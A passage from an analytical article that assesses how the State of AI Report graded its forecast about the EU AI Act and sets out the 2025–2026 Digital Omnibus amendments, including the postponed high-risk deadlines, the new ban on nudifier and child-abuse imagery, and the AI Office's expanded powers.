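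The grade has a better justification than the one on the scorecard. Benaich's launch essay described the Act as "wobbling", with few states compliant, leaders calling it confusing, and pressure growing for a pause. Under the grading rules, a partial can be "a threshold that was approached but not crossed". A postponement that several governments wanted and Virkkunen would not rule out fits that description quite well. The reliance on the Code also supports the grade more strongly if the Act's negotiators were right that the Code's drafters were narrowing the law, and the four risks that the final Code makes compulsory do not include fundamental rights or democracy in general. *A Year of Contending Forces* paraphrased the forecast as saying that lawmakers would "refrain from strict enforcement". On that reading, the delays in designating authorities and the leniency towards signatories are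 both relevant.

A grade of partial is therefore defensible but generous. A miss would also have been defensible, because no deadline had moved and the officials asking for a delay mostly cited late standards as the reason.

The State of AI Report acknowledges that grading its own forecasts involves judgment, and promises never to edit a prediction's wording or quietly revise a verdict. That promise ruled out quietly upgrading the forecast after the EU postponed the high-risk duties in 2026, and the scorecard still shows a partial grade. The promise does not prevent the original grade from being too generous.

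Air Street had also published criticism of the Act during the forecast window. Max Cutler, an independent writer whom Benaich edited, argued in mid-2025 that Europe's AI rules would quite likely be obsolete before they fully applied. He quoted the founder of a Berlin automation agency, who said that about 60% of its prototypes for mid-sized German firms never left the lab because potential clients were unsure how to comply. A publisher critical of the Act has some reason to see signs that lawmakers agree. But Cutler described the EU as "ostensibly oblivious" to AI's progress, which is hard to reconcile with lawmakers worrying that they had gone too far.

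The AI Act forecast's partial grade makes a modest difference to the published scores. The ten forecasts from 2024 received five hits, two partials and three misses. With half credit for partials, the score is (5 + 2 × ½) / 10, or 60%. It would have been 65% if the AI Act forecast had been graded a hit, and 55% if graded a miss. Benaich's launch essay gave the result as 5/10, which counts only the hits.

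The partial grade matters more to the State of AI Report's policy record. As of July 2026, the report had six graded policy forecasts, with three hits, two partials and one miss, for a score of 67%. The other partial was for the 2023 prediction about an election investigation that had not happened. If both partials had been misses, the score would have been 50%.

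## The Digital Omnibus and the new deadlines

On 19 November 2025, 41 days after the forecast received its grade, the Commission proposed the kind of delay its spokesman had ruled out in July. Its bill, the Digital Omnibus on AI, also made smaller amendments to the AI Act. The Parliament and the Council had to adopt the bill before 2 August 2026, when the largest group of high-risk duties was due to begin.

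### A delay tied to the standards

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have used a four-step mechanism to start the high-risk duties, with a latest starting date but no fixed one.

1. The Commission would judge whether companies had adequate help with complying. The help could be harmonised standards, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission adopts itself) or Commission guidelines.
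2. If the help was adequate, the Commission would adopt a decision confirming this.
3. The duties would begin six months after the decision for Annex III systems, such as hiring tools, and twelve months after it for AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices.
4. If the Commission made no decision, or made it too late, the duties would begin anyway on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

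If the Commission had confirmed on 1 March 2027 that the help was adequate, the duties would have begun on 1 September 2027 for a hiring tool and on 1 March 2028 for a medical device. A decision on 1 September 2027 would have had no effect, because both waiting periods would have ended after the final dates. The Commission could also have relied on its own guidelines, so the duties might have begun before the standards were finished.

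In its less prominent proposals, the Commission wanted to end companies' duty to make their staff sufficiently "AI literate" and to extend the concessions for small firms to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. It also wanted to drop a registration requirement, give providers more time to mark AI-generated content, and put the AI Office in charge of more AI systems.

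### Negotiations in 2026

The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026, calling simpler AI rules "essential for ensuring the EU's digital sovereignty" and promising greater legal certainty, according to its announcement, reproduced in EACCNY's *Council Agrees Position to Streamline Rules on Artificial Intelligence*. Five days later, the Parliament's two lead committees backed a postponement by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The full Parliament also backed it on 26 March, by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records.

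The Parliament's position replaced the conditional start with fixed dates. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* gives the reason as "predictability and legal certainty". Under the Commission's mechanism, the maker of a hiring tool might have had only six months' notice, without knowing beforehand when that period would begin. The final law also uses fixed dates. They are the latest start dates possible under the Commission's proposal, so companies get the longest delay it allowed even if the standards arrive early.

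Negotiators from the European Parliament and the Council failed to reach a deal in April. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the failure to disagreements over Annex I, the list of products that already have their own EU safety laws. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that they reached a deal in early May. The Council says the compromise limits the AI Act where a product's own safety law has similar requirements for AI.

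The final law eases the rules for products in three ways that were not in the Commission's proposal. First, it takes machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk regime, and the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law. Second, the Commission can lift particular AI Act duties for other products whose own laws protect people equally well. Third, the law narrows the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. Software that only improves a machine's performance or convenience no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger someone.

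On most other points, the legislators were stricter than the Commission.

| Subject | The 2024 Act | Commission proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | Companies must ensure that staff know enough | Governments and the Commission encourage companies to do so | Companies must support staff learning, but need not guarantee a level |
| Systems in Annex III fields that the provider judges not to be high-risk | Provider must register them | No registration | Registration with fewer details |
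| Marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before August 2026 | From 2 August 2026 | By 2 February 2027 | By 2 December 2026 |
| Maximum fines for small mid-caps | Same as for large companies | Lower maximum for all breaches | Lower maximum, except for banned practices |
| Use of sensitive personal data to detect bias | Providers of high-risk systems, if strictly necessary | All providers and deployers, if necessary | All providers and deployers, if strictly necessary |

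The Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the result as 423 votes for, 57 against and 174 abstentions. Counting abstentions, support fell from 89% of those voting in March to 65% in June, mostly because more members abstained. The March and June texts both postponed the high-risk duties, so the postponement itself probably doesn't explain the drop.

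The Council approved the law on 29 June. The Official Journal published it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original high-risk deadline.

### Old and new dates

The table compares the 2024 timetable with the one in the European Union's amending regulation.

| Obligation | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in Annex III fields | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
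| High-risk systems in Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, newer systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling users that they are talking to a machine | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Fines on providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
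| Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |
| National sandboxes, where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on sexual deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

Under the 2024 timetable, a company that sells software for sorting job applications had to meet the high-risk requirements by 2 August 2026. It now has until 2 December 2027, 16 months longer. In the meantime, it must still follow the rules that already apply. For example, its software may not breach the ban on reading emotions in the workplace, and if the software interviews applicants through a chatbot, they must know that they are talking to a machine.

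For some products the delay could last much longer than 16 months, because systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and a later start date exempts more of them. Under the old timetable, a hiring tool first sold in October 2026 would have had to comply from the start. Under the new one, its provider can keep selling it after December 2027 without complying, as long as the design stays substantially the same. The legislators made clear in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose, that the exemption covers every later unit of the same type and model. The effect will depend on which software updates count as significant changes. A provider that rebuilds its product around a new model every year may get little from the exemption, but one that leaves an old ranking formula unchanged could benefit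 for many years.

### What became stricter

The amending regulation also bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. These include "nudifier" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into nude or sexual images. The regulation bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material as well. The European Commission counts the two bans together as the Act's ninth prohibited practice.

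The ban covers general image generators as well as apps that advertise this purpose. A provider breaks it by selling a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images out of it without significant technical modification, and the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards to prevent this and correct misuse. An organisation that uses an AI system breaks the ban only if it sets out to make the prohibited material. The rule on intimate images does not cover cartoons and other unrealistic depictions. Because these are banned practices, the Act's highest fines apply.

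The AI Office also gained power. It becomes the main supervisor of AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some sectors. The Commission had proposed to define the Office's powers over these systems later, but the legislators wrote them into the law. The Office can inspect business premises, question staff, make a company's promises legally binding, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. The Commission estimated that its original, somewhat different plan would need 53 full-time staff, 15 of them moved from other work. Central supervision gives large companies less chance to benefit from the slow start in many member states, but it isn't purely a tightening, because it may suit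 those that prefer dealing with one regulator.

### Why the EU delayed the duties

In its proposal, the Commission gave practical reasons for the delay, citing missing standards and guidance and delays in appointing national authorities and the bodies that certify products. It argued that these gaps would raise companies' costs and slow innovation. The Parliament and the Council kept this reasoning almost word for word in the final recitals. Late standards were a real problem, and the original mechanism supports the Commission's account because it would have ended the delay early if help for companies had arrived.

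Competitiveness was a second official motive. The Commission presented the bill as part of a programme to "lighten the regulatory burdens" on people, businesses and administrations, and estimated savings of €297–433 million. According to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission had put forward ten such omnibus packages since February 2025, following a call from EU leaders. The others covered areas such as farming, chemicals, defence and cars. The AI Act was therefore one target of a general campaign to reduce regulation, and would probably have been included even if nobody had regretted that particular law.

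The Commission began preparing the omnibus before the forecast was graded. Its officials discussed simplification with member states in June and September 2025, and a public call for evidence ran from 16 September to 14 October. But the Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, which digital rights groups had demanded in July. It argued that the amendments were "technical in nature" and left no policy options to compare. This argument is unconvincing, because the legislators later chose a different option for the most important amendment, the delay.

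Good evidence indicates that companies influenced the outcome. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026), a law firm briefing, attributes the amendments to "sustained industry pressure" and doubts about whether the guidance would be ready. The large European companies that wrote to von der Leyen in July 2025 had asked for a two-year delay. They got 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 months for Annex I products, but no delay for the duties on general-purpose models.

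The case for American pressure is weaker. Commentators had reported requests from the US government in 2025, and a European law would be unlikely to mention them as a reason. But the largest American AI developers had the most to gain from a delay to the model duties, and the EU delayed neither those duties nor the power to fine model providers.

Some passages in the final law suggest that the Parliament and the Council, the lawmakers in the strict sense, thought parts of the Act went too far. They wrote that the old definition of a safety component risked making more systems high-risk than was "justified by the risk-based approach". They also conceded that strict training duties did not suit every company and that the registration rules should be "more proportionate". However, these passages concern peripheral parts of the high-risk regime. The recitals attribute the postponement of its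 main duties to delays in preparing standards and setting up authorities, and none of them describes those duties as excessive.

### Rollback, repair or more time

Digital rights groups warned in 2025 that opponents would use the slow implementation as an excuse to weaken the Act. The final text partly confirms their warning. Anyone a hiring tool unfairly rejects in early 2027 will not have the protection that the 2024 Act promised by then. Some tools will stay exempt after the duties begin, and some AI in products will never count as high-risk. The Commission argued that its proposal would not alter the Act's effect on fundamental rights because it did not change which systems were covered or what was required of them. That was a fair description of most of the proposal, but it left out the harm from delay, and it does not apply to the final law, which narrows the definition of a safety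 component.

The EU institutions present the changes as a repair that keeps the Act's structure intact. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) similarly warns companies against treating the law as a broad pause. The bans, the transparency duties and the rules for general-purpose models support this reading. The content of the high-risk duties does too, since the maker of a hiring tool will eventually have to do nearly everything the 2024 Act required.

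Vera Lúcia Raposo regards that last point as the failure. She had already argued that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU has only given itself more time. She is mostly right about Annex III systems. Small mid-caps get simpler paperwork, but the core requirements remain, and a company that found them unworkable in 2026 will probably find them unworkable in December 2027. Her criticism applies less well to products, because the changes for machinery and safety components are substantive and permanent.

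The three readings conflict less than they seem to because they mainly cover different parts of the law. The amendments reduced protection during the delay and for some products afterwards, but kept the main burdens on new Annex III systems.

### The position in December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the ban on nudifiers took effect and the grace period for marking AI-generated content ended. By then, the new deadlines for high-risk systems had not changed again, and the first was a year away.

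Whether that date holds may depend on the standards. When the legislators adopted the amendments in the summer of 2026, they still described the standards as delayed. They told the Commission to have the standards and other support ready "in due time", and to request further standards to help companies comply with the AI Act and product safety laws together. But with fixed dates, the start of the duties no longer formally depends on the standards. If the standards are late again, companies will face the same difficulty as in 2025, and only another amendment could give them more time.

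Some of the Commission's guidance will arrive shortly before companies must comply, even if the Commission meets every deadline. Its guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, which leaves the maker of a hiring tool three months to use it before the duties for such tools begin. Its guidelines on combining the AI Act with product safety laws are due by 1 August 2027, a year before the duties for those products begin.

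The Commission could soften the AI Act further without a new law. By 2 August 2027, it must specify which of the Act's duties it will limit for products whose own safety laws offer equivalent protection. The Parliament or the Council can block its choices within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. The written conditions are strict, since the overall level of protection must not fall, but the Commission will make the initial decision on what counts as equivalent.
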